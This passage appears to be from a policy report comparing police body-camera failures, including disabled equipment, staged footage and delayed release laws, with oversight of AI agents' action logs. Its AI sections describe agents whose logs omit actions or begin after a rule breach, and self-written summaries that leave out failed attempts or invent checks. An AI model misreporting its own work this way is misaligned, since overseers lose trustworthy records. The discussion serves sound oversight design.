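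If officers deliberately choose not to record, footage should be missing more often from encounters that would embarrass them. Researchers can use complaints to identify such encounters without relying on footage. Victoria Police reviewed complaints of assault by officers from the first three months of 2021 and found footage for 22 of the 30 incidents that required it, or 73.3%. That is below the general rate of 83.6%, but with only 30 incidents the difference could easily be due to chance.

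A larger sample would still be biased. Supervisors in Victoria told the auditors that knowing footage exists often settles a complaint before it becomes formal. In the review, footage cleared the officers in 21 of the 22 recorded incidents. If footage tends to end weak complaints early, unrecorded encounters will make up an unusually large share of the remaining formal complaints, even if every missing recording was an accident.

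The same caution applies to recent figures from Suffolk County, New York. *Suffolk officers fail to comply with body camera policies in increasing numbers* (O'Keeffe, 2026) reports that the county's Human Rights Commission found breaches of camera policy in 179 of 336 Internal Affairs cases (53%) in the year to May 2026, up from 83 of 268 (31%) the year before. The most common breach was turning off the sound, followed by turning off the camera or never activating it.

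The 53% figure covers only cases already under investigation, so it does not estimate how often Suffolk officers break the rules in general. The police union's president compared the 179 breaches with tens of thousands of police interactions, which understates the problem because the commission did not check the cameras in all of them. He also pointed out that policy sometimes requires officers to turn a camera off, and that equipment fails. A civil rights lawyer quoted by O'Keeffe doubted that, four years after the cameras arrived, inexperience or equipment faults could explain the increase. Part of the increase may come from closer checking, because the department says it has expanded its reviews of camera use.

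Suffolk has since changed the mute function so that officers must physically hold it, which means they can no longer mute the sound and forget to restore it. If muting becomes much rarer, many of the earlier cases were probably oversights rather than choices, but if it continues at the same rate, forgetfulness was not the main cause.

### Confusion at the immigration agencies

The best recent evidence about unclear rules comes from *Federal Law Enforcement* (2026), a report by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. The report covers two agencies of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Customs and Border Protection (CBP) began issuing cameras in fiscal year 2021, and Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) began in fiscal year 2024.

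Staff at six of the ten locations GAO reviewed were unsure when they had to turn on their cameras, including during vehicle searches, interviews in custody and the transport of detainees, according to Walker (2026), in *ICE says no to automatic body-cams*. Some described camera use as "up to interpretation". KSL's *ICE rejects suggestion that its officers wear body cameras that automatically activate* reports that staff at one ICE office were so uncertain that they had not begun using the cameras even after training.

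GAO obtained this evidence through interviews, and comparing videos with dispatch records could not have provided it. Officers who would rather not record have a reason to claim confusion, so the interviews do not rule out the possibility that officers chose not to record. But the confusion is plausible, because most offices at both agencies had no specific guidance for their own kind of work, and a general rule does not specify what an officer should do on an undercover operation.

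ICE and CBP almost never enforced their camera policies. Walker reports that ICE issued no written reprimands for breaking camera policy from the start of the programme through September 2025, and CBP issued one. Perfect compliance would also produce such low numbers, but what staff told GAO makes that hard to believe.

Both agencies do review footage every month to check that staff have categorised it properly. Phoenix supervisors similarly check activation by inspecting one randomly chosen video per officer each week, according to CrimeSolutions. Such reviews can catch a wrong label or a late start, but not an event that nobody recorded, because reviewers see only existing videos.

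### The dispute over automatic activation

Cameras that start automatically seem an obvious solution when officers forget, hesitate or run out of time. CBP's cameras start when an officer draws a firearm or turns on emergency lights, while ICE's do not. GAO recommended that ICE add such controls, arguing that they would be particularly useful when "unexpected and unplanned incidents, unrelated to sensitive operations," lead to the use of force. Officers have the least time to think about a camera during these incidents.

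DHS accepted GAO's six other recommendations but rejected this one. It said that ordinary movement could set off a camera by mistake and record conversations with informants or victims, or people exercising their First Amendment rights, and that officers already have to turn on their cameras at the start of planned enforcement operations. GAO replied that DHS had not considered where automatic activation could work, or what other controls might ensure that officers record when they should (quoted in The Highland County Press, *Nonpartisan government watchdog recommends automated activation of ICE body cameras*).

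The privacy concern is reasonable, but how serious it is depends on what triggers the camera. A conversation with an informant is unlikely to involve emergency lights. A faulty holster sensor is a greater risk, and so is a system like Portland's, where one officer's trigger also starts the cameras of nearby colleagues, one of whom might be interviewing a victim. An agency can delete an accidental recording or restrict who sees it, which may not reassure the informant, but it can't recover a recording that was never made.

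GAO's main argument concerned unplanned operations, so DHS's point about planned ones does not answer it. DHS also oversees CBP, which already uses automatic activation, so it should be able to find out how often CBP's cameras start by mistake and what they record when they do. That information would be more useful than a general warning about operational risk.

Supporters of triggers also lack good figures. The Council on Criminal Justice's policy assessment says only that triggers "may support improved documentation" of encounters. *Activate Compliance* ends by discussing automatic activation, because suspicion that officers deliberately leave cameras off can damage relations with the public, but its data concern cameras that officers start themselves. The Phoenix and Anaheim studies examine officers' own decisions to record, so they don't measure what a trigger adds either.

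A useful test would be to list drawn weapons or activated emergency lights from a source other than the camera, check how many have video before and after triggers are introduced, and count false starts. The overall activation rate would be a poor measure. In the earlier example, officers failed to record 390 of 1,200 events. If 12 of those involved a drawn gun and a trigger captured every one, the activation rate would rise only from 67.5% to 68.5%, but the department would gain footage of perhaps its 12 most serious encounters.

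Triggers would not prevent muting, the most common breach in Suffolk. They also work only if the officer is wearing a camera. According to KSL, the ICE officers who shot and killed Lorenzo Salgado Araujo in Houston in July 2026 were not wearing cameras.

### Comparing an agent's log with other records

Reviewing an AI agent's action log has the same weakness as Phoenix's weekly video check, because an inspector can examine the entries that exist but will not find an action that the log omits. To find omissions, an inspector can start from the records that many of the systems agents act on keep, such as mail servers, databases and payment services. For the purchasing agent in the earlier example, an inspector could list every order under the agent's account in the purchasing system and every message from its address on the mail server, then look for each one in the log. Any order or message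 missing from the log is a gap. Checking the log entries against the orders is also useful, because an entry without an order may mean that the action failed or that the entry is false.

Victoria's auditors checked 140 jobs by hand, but a program could compare every record. That would be much easier if the agent's software gave each action a number and the receiving system stored the same number. Otherwise the inspector has to match records by time and content, and might not be able to tell which records belong together if an agent places five similar orders in a minute. The agent also needs its own account, because if it shares an employee's login, the purchasing system's records may not show which of them placed an order.

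Victoria issued its cameras first and then spent years looking for a list of events to compare the footage with. A logging rule could avoid this problem by requiring the deployer to list, before an agent starts work, every system it can act on and the records each system keeps. An incomplete list would repeat the error in the 73% example, because the log might match the purchasing system's records perfectly even though the agent had also changed files on an unlisted server.

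A deployer that runs its own purchasing system and mail server may be able to alter their records as well as the log, so a supplier's copy of an email or a bank's record of a payment is better evidence for checking the log. Some actions leave no other record to compare with the log, such as attempts that a policy check blocked and, in many systems, file reads. A rule requiring regular comparisons could therefore begin with payments and messages to outsiders, because another organisation almost always has a record of them.

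## Investigations of disabled cameras, staged footage and lost recordings

Comparing footage with dispatch records can reveal that a recording is missing, but rarely why. Investigators of a single incident can sometimes find the reason by examining the equipment, questioning the officers and comparing several recordings of it. Some of the best-documented cases involve dashboard cameras in patrol cars, which officers can defeat in much the same ways as body cameras. Press reports of these cases sometimes fail to distinguish between proven tampering, suspected tampering and broken equipment, which call for different remedies.

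### Missing antennas in Los Angeles

Patrol cars in Los Angeles had cameras that started automatically when officers turned on the emergency lights and siren. Officers wore belt transmitters that sent their voices to two antennas inside the car. In July 2013 a supervisor in the Southeast Division noticed that a few cars were missing antennas. According to the Los Angeles Times' *LAPD officers tampered with in-car recording equipment, records show* (2014), the department then checked the division's whole fleet and found 72 of about 160 antennas gone. Another 20 were missing from cars in nearby divisions.

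The camera in a car without antennas still started when it should and saved a video, but the range at which it picked up voices fell by as much as a third, so the sound faded out sooner as the officers walked away. An automatic trigger could not have prevented this loss of audio, which also would not have shown up in a count of videos.

Nobody established who removed the antennas. Several shifts shared each car, the cars had carried cameras since 2010, and commanders decided an investigation would be futile. The evidence of tampering is therefore circumstantial, but fairly strong. The antennas unscrew by hand, so a few may have come loose, but accidents are unlikely to explain the loss of 45% of one division's antennas. The department warned officers and ordered them to check both antennas at the start and end of every shift. By April 2014, it had found only one more missing antenna.

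That last figure depends on officers doing the checks. The Los Angeles Police Commission Office of the Inspector General's *Review of Video Recordings of Arrestee Transports, Southeast Area* (2014) examined 40 daily activity reports from March 2014 and found no indication in 11 that officers had made the required inspections. In the same month, the department found dozens of belt transmitters missing or damaged in the division. Some officers may have switched from one piece of equipment to another, although transmitters also break and get lost in ordinary use. This time the department opened a formal investigation.

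The police chief told the president of the civilian Police Commission, which oversees the department, in September 2013 but left the other members uninformed for months, for which he and his aides later apologised (Associated Press, 2014). The department said it knew of no case in which poor sound had prevented it from judging an officer's conduct. This is not very reassuring, because nobody can tell what was said in an unrecorded conversation.

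The inspector general's staff also watched rear-seat video of 43 journeys with arrested people and saw a sergeant use force on a handcuffed woman, which the sergeant had never reported. A commander had promised in 2010 that staff would regularly watch these videos to check seatbelt use, but nobody in Southeast had done so.

### Silent dashboard cameras in Chicago

On 20 October 2014, Chicago police officer Jason Van Dyke shot 17-year-old Laquan McDonald 16 times. Five police cars at the scene had dashboard cameras, but two captured video and none captured sound.

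The silent footage drew attention to the Chicago police's other dashboard cameras. Konkol and Biasco (2015), in *80 Percent of Chicago Police Dashcams Don't Properly Record Audio*, reported that the department's own review found 80% of its 850 camera systems recorded no sound. The department blamed operator error and "in some cases intentional destruction". On any given day, about 12% also had video problems.

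The department did not say how many failures had each cause, so the 80% is not a rate of tampering. Neglect by the city may also have contributed to the failures. The extended warranty on the cameras ran out in September 2012, and the city did not sign a new repair contract until December 2014, although it paid for some emergency repairs in between.

*Chicago Police Hid Mics, Destroyed Dashcams To Block Audio, Records Show* (Konkol and Biasco, 2016) draws on a review of more than 1,800 maintenance logs. Between September 2014 and July 2015, technicians reported 90 cases in which a car had no microphones and 13 in which it had one instead of two. On another 30 occasions, they found that officers had either not activated the sound or had "intentionally defeated" it. The logs cannot give a count of proven tampering, because the last category combines forgetting with sabotage and a missing microphone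 could have been hidden, lost or stolen.

The histories of three cars at the McDonald shooting show how hard it is to tell the causes apart:

| Car | Before the shooting | On the night | Afterward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6412, used by Van Dyke and his partner | Technicians repaired "intentional damage" on 8 October | Video without sound | A review of ten videos in November found that officers had not synced the microphones |
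| 8489 | Repair request on 15 October | No video, "disk error" | Technicians found no problem on 31 October, then a hardware failure that took over four months to fix |
| 8756 | No repair requests in October, 124 videos that month | No video, "power issue" | Repair request on 23 November, after which technicians found no problem |

The first car has the clearest sign of tampering, but technicians repaired the damage 12 days before the shooting, so it does not explain the missing sound. Unsynced microphones could result from carelessness or intent. The second car probably had a real fault. The third recorded normally for most of the month, failed at the scene of a police shooting and later passed inspection, so somebody may have interfered with it or it may have had an intermittent fault.

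The interim police superintendent responded with reprimands and suspensions of up to three days. The department then reported that officers were uploading over 70% more video at the end of their shifts. The quick increase suggests that officers had caused much of the problem, although an uploaded video can still be silent. The police union's president asked how the department could distinguish deliberate damage from a mechanical fault, which was a fair question given the maintenance logs.

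The city's inspector general later recommended discipline for four officers for not making sure that their dashboard cameras recorded the shooting, according to Axios' *Watchdog finds Chicago police covered up details of Laquan McDonald shooting* (2019). This approach avoids the union president's question because it requires evidence only that an officer neglected a duty to check the camera, not that the officer intended to sabotage it.

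The US Justice Department made a broader finding in a 2017 report described by The Intercept (2017). It concluded that Chicago police had a widespread culture of covering up misconduct, which included tampering with video and audio evidence. This finding is about the police department as a whole and does not establish what happened to any of the cars in the table.

### A staged search in Baltimore

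In the best-proven case of a misleading recording, a Baltimore officer admitted staging it. *Pinheiro v. State of Maryland* (2020), a Maryland Court of Special Appeals decision, sets out the facts.

On 24 January 2017 Richard Pinheiro and other officers searched an alley where a colleague had seen suspected drug deals. Their cameras were recording when they found a bag of 22 capsules of suspected heroin. They left the alley and stopped recording. Pinheiro then went back alone and found a second bag. When he brought it out to show the others, he was reminded that his camera was off.

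Pinheiro returned to the alley, put the bag in a can and placed the can under some rubbish. Then he walked out, pressed the record button, announced that he was going to check the alley, went back in and "found" the drugs. He did not know that the camera also saved the 30 seconds before he pressed record, without sound, so the video began with him hiding the bag. He uploaded it at the end of his shift without noting that the search was a re-enactment.

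Prosecutors charged a man with possessing the drugs. According to the court, the prosecutor on that case noticed what the video seemed to show and asked Pinheiro about it. The Intercept (2017) reported that the defendant, who could not afford $50,000 bail, was in jail for about seven months and was released only after the public defender's office sent the video to prosecutors. In both accounts, the evidence was in the file for months before it helped him.

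Pinheiro told the prosecutor that the department would "ding us for holidays" if officers forgot to record. The rules allowed an officer to admit such a failure, and required him to give the reason on camera or in writing as soon as practicable. The trial judge treated the failure to record as only a breach of police rules, but found that making a video to disguise it was a crime. The judge convicted Pinheiro of fabricating evidence and misconduct in office and sentenced him to three years, suspending all but the time he had already served. The appeal court upheld both convictions in March 2020.

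The courts did not find that Pinheiro had planted drugs that had not already been in the alley. His defence was that the video was a truthful re-enactment, but he conceded that he could not have put the bag back exactly where he had found it. The video's time stamp also gave the wrong time for the discovery.

By January 2018 prosecutors had dropped more than 100 other cases connected to Pinheiro, according to HuffPost. An officer who has faked one search is of little use as a witness in other cases, so the dropped cases do not show that he staged evidence in all of them. The public defender's office also said it had found a second video, which appeared to show different officers manufacturing evidence. That was an allegation when The Intercept reported it, and Pinheiro's conviction is not evidence for it.

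### Covered cameras and other people's footage

Chicago's Civilian Office of Police Accountability (COPA) investigates complaints against the city's police. According to a summary on its website, COPA found systemic failures in activating cameras and retaining footage. But the full *Report on Non-Compliance with Body-Worn Camera Regulations* (2021) is about activation and contains no findings on how long police kept footage or whether they lost any.

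COPA reviewed 96 investigations opened between January 2018 and August 2020, which included 186 allegations that officers had broken the camera rules. It had upheld 68 of the allegations, and the other 118 had ended differently or were still open. In 49% of the upheld allegations the officer never activated the camera, and in 48% the officer started late or stopped early. In the remaining two (3%), the officer deliberately covered the camera.

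The two cases arose from separate investigations. An officer and a sergeant had each gone to a domestic violence incident involving a fellow member of the department, and each covered the camera while talking to the victim. COPA found it more likely than not, the civil standard of proof, that they did so deliberately, and recommended discipline. If the cameras were running, an activation rate would still count both cases as compliant.

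COPA wrote that its review "does not prove widespread intentional violations", although it saw a pattern of disregard for the rules. Officers gave a deliberate decision not to record as the main reason in only one of the 68 upheld allegations. They said far more often that they had misunderstood the rule (19) or had not realised that the camera was off (15). These officers were facing discipline, and COPA considered many of their excuses specious, so their answers are weak evidence of how often officers acted deliberately.

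COPA also described an officer who directed a homophobic slur at someone during the protests of May 2020. A supervisor had sent officers out without cameras because the batteries were low and there was no time to recharge them fully. Although the footage was missing for an innocent reason, the officer might have escaped consequences if a bystander had not filmed the incident.

Second recordings also led to a conviction in Philadelphia. In June 2026 a jury found former officer Daniel Levitt guilty of perjury over a 2021 traffic stop, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Former Philly police officer convicted of perjury for lying about traffic stop* (2026). Levitt had testified that he saw a gun magazine poking out of a bag, which would have justified searching it. Footage from other officers' cameras showed a passenger zipping a backpack shut before putting it behind the front seats.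 Later footage showed Levitt taking the backpack from the vehicle and telling a colleague that the gun had been sticking out of a bag.

Levitt's own camera was obscured for nearly two minutes while he searched, according to court records. Prosecutors did not charge him with tampering, and the judge kept that footage from the jury after the defence objected, so nobody has proved that he blocked the lens on purpose. Levitt's lawyer plans to appeal the perjury verdict. The defence argued that he might have confused several bags, and the judge dismissed two other charges.

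An internal police review of possibly improper searches had first raised concerns about Levitt, and footage from the other officers' cameras then supplied the evidence. Such evidence exists only if colleagues are recording. The city's Citizens Police Oversight Commission (2026) audited one police district and found that officers routinely failed to activate their cameras when policy required it.

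### Why discovered cases are a poor guide to frequency

Each of these cases proves that a particular kind of failure can happen, but not how often it does. The number of discovered cases depends on how often officers tamper with recordings and how often someone notices, and both rates are unknown.

Suppose officers stage 200 recordings, 100 carelessly and 100 carefully, and investigators discover 30% of the careless ones and 1% of the careful ones. They would find 31 cases, 30 of them careless. Anyone who studied only those 31 would conclude that nearly all staged recordings are careless, although half were staged carefully. They also could not estimate the total number of staged recordings without knowing the detection rate, because 31 cases would imply about 100 at a rate of 30% and 3,100 at a rate of 1%.

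The known cases do look clumsy. Pinheiro did not know how his camera worked, and it recorded a colleague laughing while Pinheiro pretended to search. In Los Angeles, someone left antennas visibly missing from dozens of cars. Levitt gave sworn evidence about a scene that several other cameras had filmed. A colleague might expose a more careful officer, but a Chicago sergeant told Justice Department investigators that whistleblowers there were "dead on the street".

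After a scandal, people may also mistake an ordinary fault for sabotage, and Chicago's 80% figure is easy to misread this way. Case reports therefore cannot provide even a reliable minimum count of sabotage unless someone has established the cause of each failure.

These cases are more useful for comparing methods of detection. The Baltimore buffer exposed Pinheiro because he did not know about it, and many other officers must have learned of it from the publicity. Equipment checks can work even when officers know about them, but officers must not know when to expect them. A captain in Los Angeles ordered unannounced checks because an officer could remove an antenna between the inspections at the start and end of a shift. Second recordings are the hardest for an officer to control, particularly when they belong to a bystander, but they exist only by chance unless a rule requires them.

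### Where an agent's record begins

Nobody edited the Baltimore video, and a cryptographic check would have confirmed that it matched what the camera had saved. Without the buffer, it would still have been misleading, because Pinheiro chose when to start recording.

An AI agent's log can mislead in the same way. Suppose the purchasing agent in the earlier example emails the new price to the supplier before anyone has approved it. It then notices the company's rule, asks the manager for approval and sends the email again. If the log starts with the request for approval, the agent will appear to have followed the rule. Every entry is true and unaltered, but only the supplier, who received both emails, has a record of the mistake.

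The software around the agent should therefore open the log when the task arrives and keep it open until the task ends, and the agent should not be able to start a new one halfway through. Unlike the buffer, this works even if the agent has full information about it. The deployer must also keep the logs of failed and abandoned runs. Otherwise it could run a task five times and present a complete log of the only run that went well.

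Equipment checks are easier for software than for patrol cars. Before each task, a program can carry out a harmless test action and confirm that it appears in the log with all its fields. If the check fails, the agent can be blocked from starting. COPA proposed a similar rule for Chicago that would bar officers without a working camera from law enforcement work. The police department objected that this would take officers off the street in emergencies. That objection matters little for most office work, where a delayed purchase order is usually a much smaller problem, but it would matter for an agent that handles urgent requests.

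Many agents also finish a task by writing a summary of what they did. The language model that writes it may omit a failed attempt or describe a check that never took place, whether or not anything like intent is involved. The summary is closer to an officer's written report than to camera footage. A log written by the agent, as in the sleep-support prototype, has the same problem because it is also the agent's account of its own conduct.

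Summaries are still worth keeping because they are much quicker to read than a log, and an investigator can compare them with the log, much as the Philadelphia prosecutors compared Levitt's testimony with his colleagues' footage. But that comparison requires a log that the agent did not write, so a logging rule should not accept a summary in place of the log.

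## Laws and disclosure records on who controls footage

The video of Richard Pinheiro's staged search took months to become public, but footage of police killings often remains unreleased for much longer. ProPublica, a nonprofit newsroom, examined the 101 killings by US police in June 2022, which involved 131 agencies in 34 states. It confirmed that body-camera video existed for 79 of them. More than a year later, the authorities or victims' families had released video of 33 of those 79 killings (42%).

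ProPublica then requested the other 46 videos. Agencies refused or did not answer in 26 cases, asked for a fee in 14 and eventually handed over the footage for free in six. The fees ranged from $19 to nearly $16,000. A requester who paid all of them would have had video of 53 of the 79 deaths (67%), so the 42% understates what a persistent and well-funded person could get. June alone is also a small sample. If it was typical, the share released over a longer period could plausibly be from 32% to 53%.

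### How departments keep control

Eleven departments in ProPublica's review said they could not release footage while an investigation was open. Authorities in Savannah, Georgia, gave this reason for withholding video of a fatal shooting from the public and the dead man's family. Pennsylvania lets police and prosecutors withhold video they consider evidence, and anyone requesting video must do so within 60 days of the incident, in person or by certified mail. Philadelphia's police had killed at least 27 people since the city signed a $12.5 million camera contract in 2017, and the public had seen body-camera video of two of those deaths.

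Many departments have no rule on releasing footage. When the Police Executive Research Forum reviewed 127 camera policies in 2023, only 14% mentioned releasing footage after critical incidents, such as police shootings. A written rule may not help much either. The New York Police Department (NYPD) had a policy of releasing such footage within 30 days, but ProPublica found that it had released video of 64 out of 380 incidents and had met the deadline twice. The department blamed privacy concerns, local laws and unspecified department policies. In 2026 the city announced a new policy with the same deadline. According to Police1's *NYPD tightens bodycam policy to 30-day release of most critical incident videos*, the new policy formalises existing practice. Unless that practice has improved a great deal since ProPublica's review, formalising it will not change anything.

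The NYPD can release footage quickly when it wants to. In September 2017 its officers fatally shot Miguel Richards in his bedroom, the first killing that an NYPD body camera recorded. A week later the department posted a compilation from four officers' cameras, and the police commissioner praised the officers' restraint. *How Police Have Undermined the Promise of Body Cameras* (Umansky and Farooq, 2023) reports that the department had not released all the footage. Richards's father watched footage at the district attorney's office and did not think it showed that the shooting was unavoidable. A department that decides what to publish and when can quickly release video that helps its case and delay the rest, though one case can't show how often this happens.

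Ordinary requests are also slow. NYC Comptroller's *NYPD Does Not Comply with FOIL Obligations for Body Worn Camera Footage* (2025) examined 5,427 requests under the state's freedom of information law. The NYPD missed the standard deadline of 25 business days in 85% of them and took 133 business days on average. Requesters who appealed won 344 times out of 355. Many refusals were probably wrong, but not necessarily nearly all of them, because people with strong cases are more likely to appeal. About 4% of all requests took over a year. The comptroller's summary puts this at 20% of cases, but that is the share of the 1,137 requests that took more than 200 business days.

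New York's Civilian Complaint Review Board, which investigates complaints against NYPD officers, also has to ask the department for footage. Its executive director told the city council that the NYPD reviews the raw footage, decides how to fulfil the request and sometimes cannot find a matching video (Darche, 2025, *Testimony of the Civilian Complaint Review Board*). In 2022, 28% of the board's 103 pending requests were more than 90 days old, according to THE CITY (2022). In 2025 the board was able to decide 80.75% of complaints that had video and 53.71% of those that did not. Complaints without video may be harder to decide for other reasons, but a gap of 27 percentage points is a good reason not to leave the search for footage to the department under investigation.

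In December 2025 the New York City Council passed a bill to end the Civilian Complaint Review Board's dependence on the police for footage. The bill would have let the board search and store footage remotely, and the police could have limited its access only where the law required (Citizens Union's *Bill Memo* (2025)). The police union objected that the bill would let people who do not understand police work second-guess officers in real time (New York City PBA's *PBA slams passage of bill giving CCRB real-time access* (2025)). Mayor Eric Adams vetoed the bill, and the council reportedly decided in January 2026 not to override the veto.

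Civil rights and legal groups point out in a letter published by Reinvent Albany (2026) that oversight agencies in Chicago, Denver, Seattle and Washington, DC, already have direct access to footage, so such access is workable. One complication in New York is that state law seals some footage. Darche said the board would need an exemption from the sealing laws to get the full benefit of the bill.

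### A court order in North Carolina, a deadline in Colorado

Under North Carolina General Statutes' *Law enforcement agency recordings*, police footage is not a public record. The law distinguishes disclosure (letting someone watch a recording at a time and place the agency chooses) from release (giving them a copy). Release to the public always requires a court order, even when a police chief wants to give her own department's footage to reporters, as UNC School of Government's *May a Police Department Release its Own Body Worn Camera Footage* explains.

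After a death or serious injury, the family or the injured person submits a notarised form asking to see the recording. The agency then has three business days to petition a court and give the judge a copy. The judge watches it in private and has seven business days from the petition to decide whether the family may see it now, later, in edited form or not at all. The head of the agency, the officers in the video and the district attorney have a right to be heard. If the judge denies the request in order to protect an investigation, the court must reconsider within 20 business days. A relative who copies the recording while watching it commits a misdemeanour, and anyone who knowingly circulates a copy commits a felony.

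A requester must file a separate petition or lawsuit to get a copy, and the court cannot award lawyers' fees even if the requester wins. An appeals court upheld the dismissal of a media petition because the petitioners had used official court forms instead of filing an action, according to the North Carolina Press Association. Defendants in the state's district courts must also use the special procedure, rather than a subpoena, to get footage for their defence (Carolina Journal's *NC Supreme Court confirms process for defendants to seek police bodycam footage*). The district attorney gets the footage from the police without a court order.

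Colorado presumes the opposite. Since 2021, section 24-31-902 of the Colorado Revised Statutes has required police to release all unedited recordings of an incident within 21 days of a request if someone has complained of misconduct. They may withhold a video if releasing it would jeopardise an active investigation, but in most cases for no more than 45 days from the allegation. The prosecutor must write down the reason for the delay at the time and publish it with the video. Police must blur images that raise substantial privacy concerns, such as nudity, medical emergencies and the inside of homes, without cutting any footage. If somebody faces criminal charges over the incident, the 21 days start later, so that the defendant has a lawyer and the video before having to object to its release. The court must hear the objection within seven days and rule within another three.

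Colorado agencies refused to give reporters footage of three police shootings because nobody had filed a formal complaint, according to Roberts's *Agencies deny reporters' requests for body-cam footage of officer-involved shootings*. The Colorado General Assembly responded with *Senate Bill 26-190* (2026), which became law in June. When police use of force kills someone, the agency must now make reasonable efforts to find the immediate family and give them the recordings within 21 days, even if nobody has complained. Release to the public still requires a complaint, although the rule for deaths does not restrict who can make one. The act also requires edited videos that police departments publish after such incidents to carry a notice that the recording has been modified, and it bars the narration from giving opinions about whether anyone broke the law.

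A family that only wants to see the video may get an answer sooner in North Carolina, where the process should take at most ten business days. But the request can be denied, and approval does not include a copy. The two states differ most when nobody takes any action, because police in North Carolina then keep the footage, while in Colorado the family of someone killed by police receives it.

North Carolina police need a judge's permission to release footage, but this evidently does not always stop them from showing the public a favorable edit before the whole recording. In January 2023, Raleigh police killed Daniel Turcios after a traffic accident. ProPublica reports that they released an edited video supporting their account that he was high on drugs and threatening them with a knife. After public pressure, they released the full video and a toxicology report, which showed something very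 different, according to a lawyer who helps families get footage. The statute required a court order for both releases.

The California Government Code lets police withhold footage of a shooting for 45 days if releasing it would substantially interfere with an investigation. To withhold it longer, they must demonstrate the interference, and after a year they need clear and convincing evidence of it. Police and requesters can still disagree about what counts as the footage. When a television station asked for recordings of a shooting in Roseville, the city provided four clips and withheld the rest, according to Mondaq. A trial court thought the clips gave too little context to satisfy the law, but found that an exemption applied to releasing more (California Court of Appeal).

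### Reasons to restrict access

Body cameras record people in distress, most of whom have done nothing wrong. *California Government Code § 7923.750* (2021) therefore exempts from public disclosure recordings that show the face or voice of a victim of sexual assault, domestic violence or child abuse. Footage can also reveal an informant's identity, which could get the informant killed, and a later court ruling could not undo that harm.

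Blurring footage helps, but it does not satisfy everyone. In *Ion Media Networks, Inc. v. West*, the Colorado Court of Appeals upheld the release of video showing a juvenile's death, with the head blurred, over the family's objections. People who knew the victim would still recognise the incident. Some families do not want footage published, and a law that treats their interests as the same as journalists' will sometimes hurt them.

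Early release can also damage a trial. Jurors may see the video at home with somebody else's commentary, and a witness who has watched it online may describe the video instead of the event. These risks are a good reason to delay release for some weeks while investigators interview people. The argument is weaker once the interviews are finished, and it hardly applies to sharing footage with an oversight body that can keep it confidential.

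### Letting officers watch first

Many police departments let officers watch the video before they give a statement. The Police Executive Research Forum recommended this in 2014 but changed its position in 2023. It now wants investigators to ask officers first what they saw, heard and believed, then show them the footage and let them clarify their account.

Many departments seem to have moved in the same direction. A 2019 analysis of 304 policies found that 92% of agencies in a federal funding programme allowed officers to watch the footage first. In the Forum's 2023 survey of 156 agencies, the share was 56%. That figure counts only agencies that allow it in all incidents, so some of the drop may come from departments that forbid it only after the most serious ones. The Forum accepts that the surveys are not strictly comparable but considers the drop too large for differences in method to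 explain.

The main case for letting officers watch their footage before they are interviewed comes from Smith (2024), in *MCCA Policy Recommendation*, written for an association of big-city police chiefs. Memory is unreliable under stress, and in a 2009 study of more than 100 officers involved in shootings, 94% reported distorted perceptions. In an experiment with simulated incidents, officers wrote reports from memory, then fixed many minor errors and some major ones after watching their footage. Smith argues that if the interview comes first, an honest mistake goes on the record and lawyers can use it to make the officer look like a liar. The director of the largest US police union has raised a similar worry about accusations of perjury, according to iNFOnews' *Group pushes for change in how police use body camera footage*.

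The experiment is less persuasive than it sounds, because reports will agree better with a video once the officer has watched it. Closer agreement does not show that the reports better describe what the officer perceived at the time, which is often the legal question after a shooting. Smith also concedes that watching footage may add details to an officer's memory that they never noticed, or cause other memories to fade. Lorie Fridell, a criminologist quoted by the Forum, notes that the video can taint the officer's memory but not the reverse. Interviewing first records the officer's account before the video can influence it, and the officer can still watch later. The better policy is therefore to interview first and treat small discrepancies as normal.

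Watching the footage first also helps a dishonest officer, who can fit a story to what the camera caught and invent the rest. The Seattle police department's chief operating officer told the Forum that he feared accounts that match the video perfectly, not accounts that differ from it. In Denver, officers may watch first but "nearly always elect not to" after talking to their lawyers, presumably because the lawyers see some risk in it.

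Portland's rule bars both the officer and the internal investigators from watching footage of a serious use of force until the first interview is over. Interviewing people before anyone reviews the record would also suit incidents in which a person approved an AI agent's action. In the earlier example, the log would show that the purchasing manager approved a new price, but not what the manager thought the approval covered, so the manager should write that down before reading the log.

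### Who stores the footage and who watches it

Most US police agencies store their footage with an outside company, but the company is not usually the legal custodian. Under North Carolina's statute, the custodian is the police agency that owns or leases the equipment or whose staff operate it. That agency decides who may watch the footage, subject to the courts.

The company's system can still make misuse easier to detect. If it records each viewing and deletion in a log that the police cannot change, an investigator can check whether an officer watched a video before making a statement. Without such a log, a rule like Portland's depends on trusting officers to follow it. Someone also has to review the log, and Victoria's police did not regularly review theirs. A camera company that depends on police contracts has little commercial reason to report suspicious viewing unprompted.

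Vendors' software can also select which footage supervisors review. In Anne Arundel County, Maryland, an Axon program selects one random recording per officer every 90 days, so neither the officer nor the supervisor can pick a flattering one. That is about four videos a year, or 0.6% of the number the average officer with a camera uploaded in the Washington trial.

Some departments do not meet even modest targets for reviewing footage. NYPD sergeants are supposed to check five random videos a month, but the department could not give the comptroller the paperwork for 87 of the 165 months requested. Some sergeants may have done the reviews without keeping the forms. The Los Angeles police collect 14,000 clips a day and in 2023 still did not allow random reviews, largely because the police union opposed them. The workload alone would not justify that, since checking 1% of the clips would mean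 140 a day, enough to keep about three people busy at ten minutes per clip.

Outside reviewers can be more useful because they can start from a list of events that doesn't depend on the footage, such as dispatch records. New York's comptroller did this and found that the NYPD could not locate footage for 36% of the emergency dispatches reviewed. Minnesota requires an independent audit of every camera programme every two years and publishes the results. Auditors of its State Patrol check a sample of dispatch events against the footage.

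### Four ways to keep an agent's log

The table compares four custody arrangements for an AI agent's action log. "People in the log" means the customers, staff and suppliers whose messages and data the log contains.

| Arrangement | Who can delete the log | Who can refuse access | Who bears the privacy risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deployer alone | Deployer | Deployer, unless a court intervenes | People in the log, if the deployer leaks or misuses it |
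| Provider alone | Provider | Provider, even against the deployer | People in the log and the deployer; one breach could expose many deployers |
| Deployer, with a copy at an independent third party | Each can delete only its own copy | Each for its own copy, unless a contract or law says otherwise | People in the log, now exposed to a breach in two places |
| Regulator with a right to request the log | Whoever stores it, at least until the request | The holder in practice, by delaying or finding nothing; the regulator can refuse outsiders | People in the requested logs, if the holder or regulator leaks them |

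Under the first arrangement, which is New York's, the deployer would control the agent's logs as the NYPD controls its footage. This is adequate for an agent that drafts internal memos but a poor choice for one that makes payments, because a customer with a complaint would have to rely on the deployer to search its own records.

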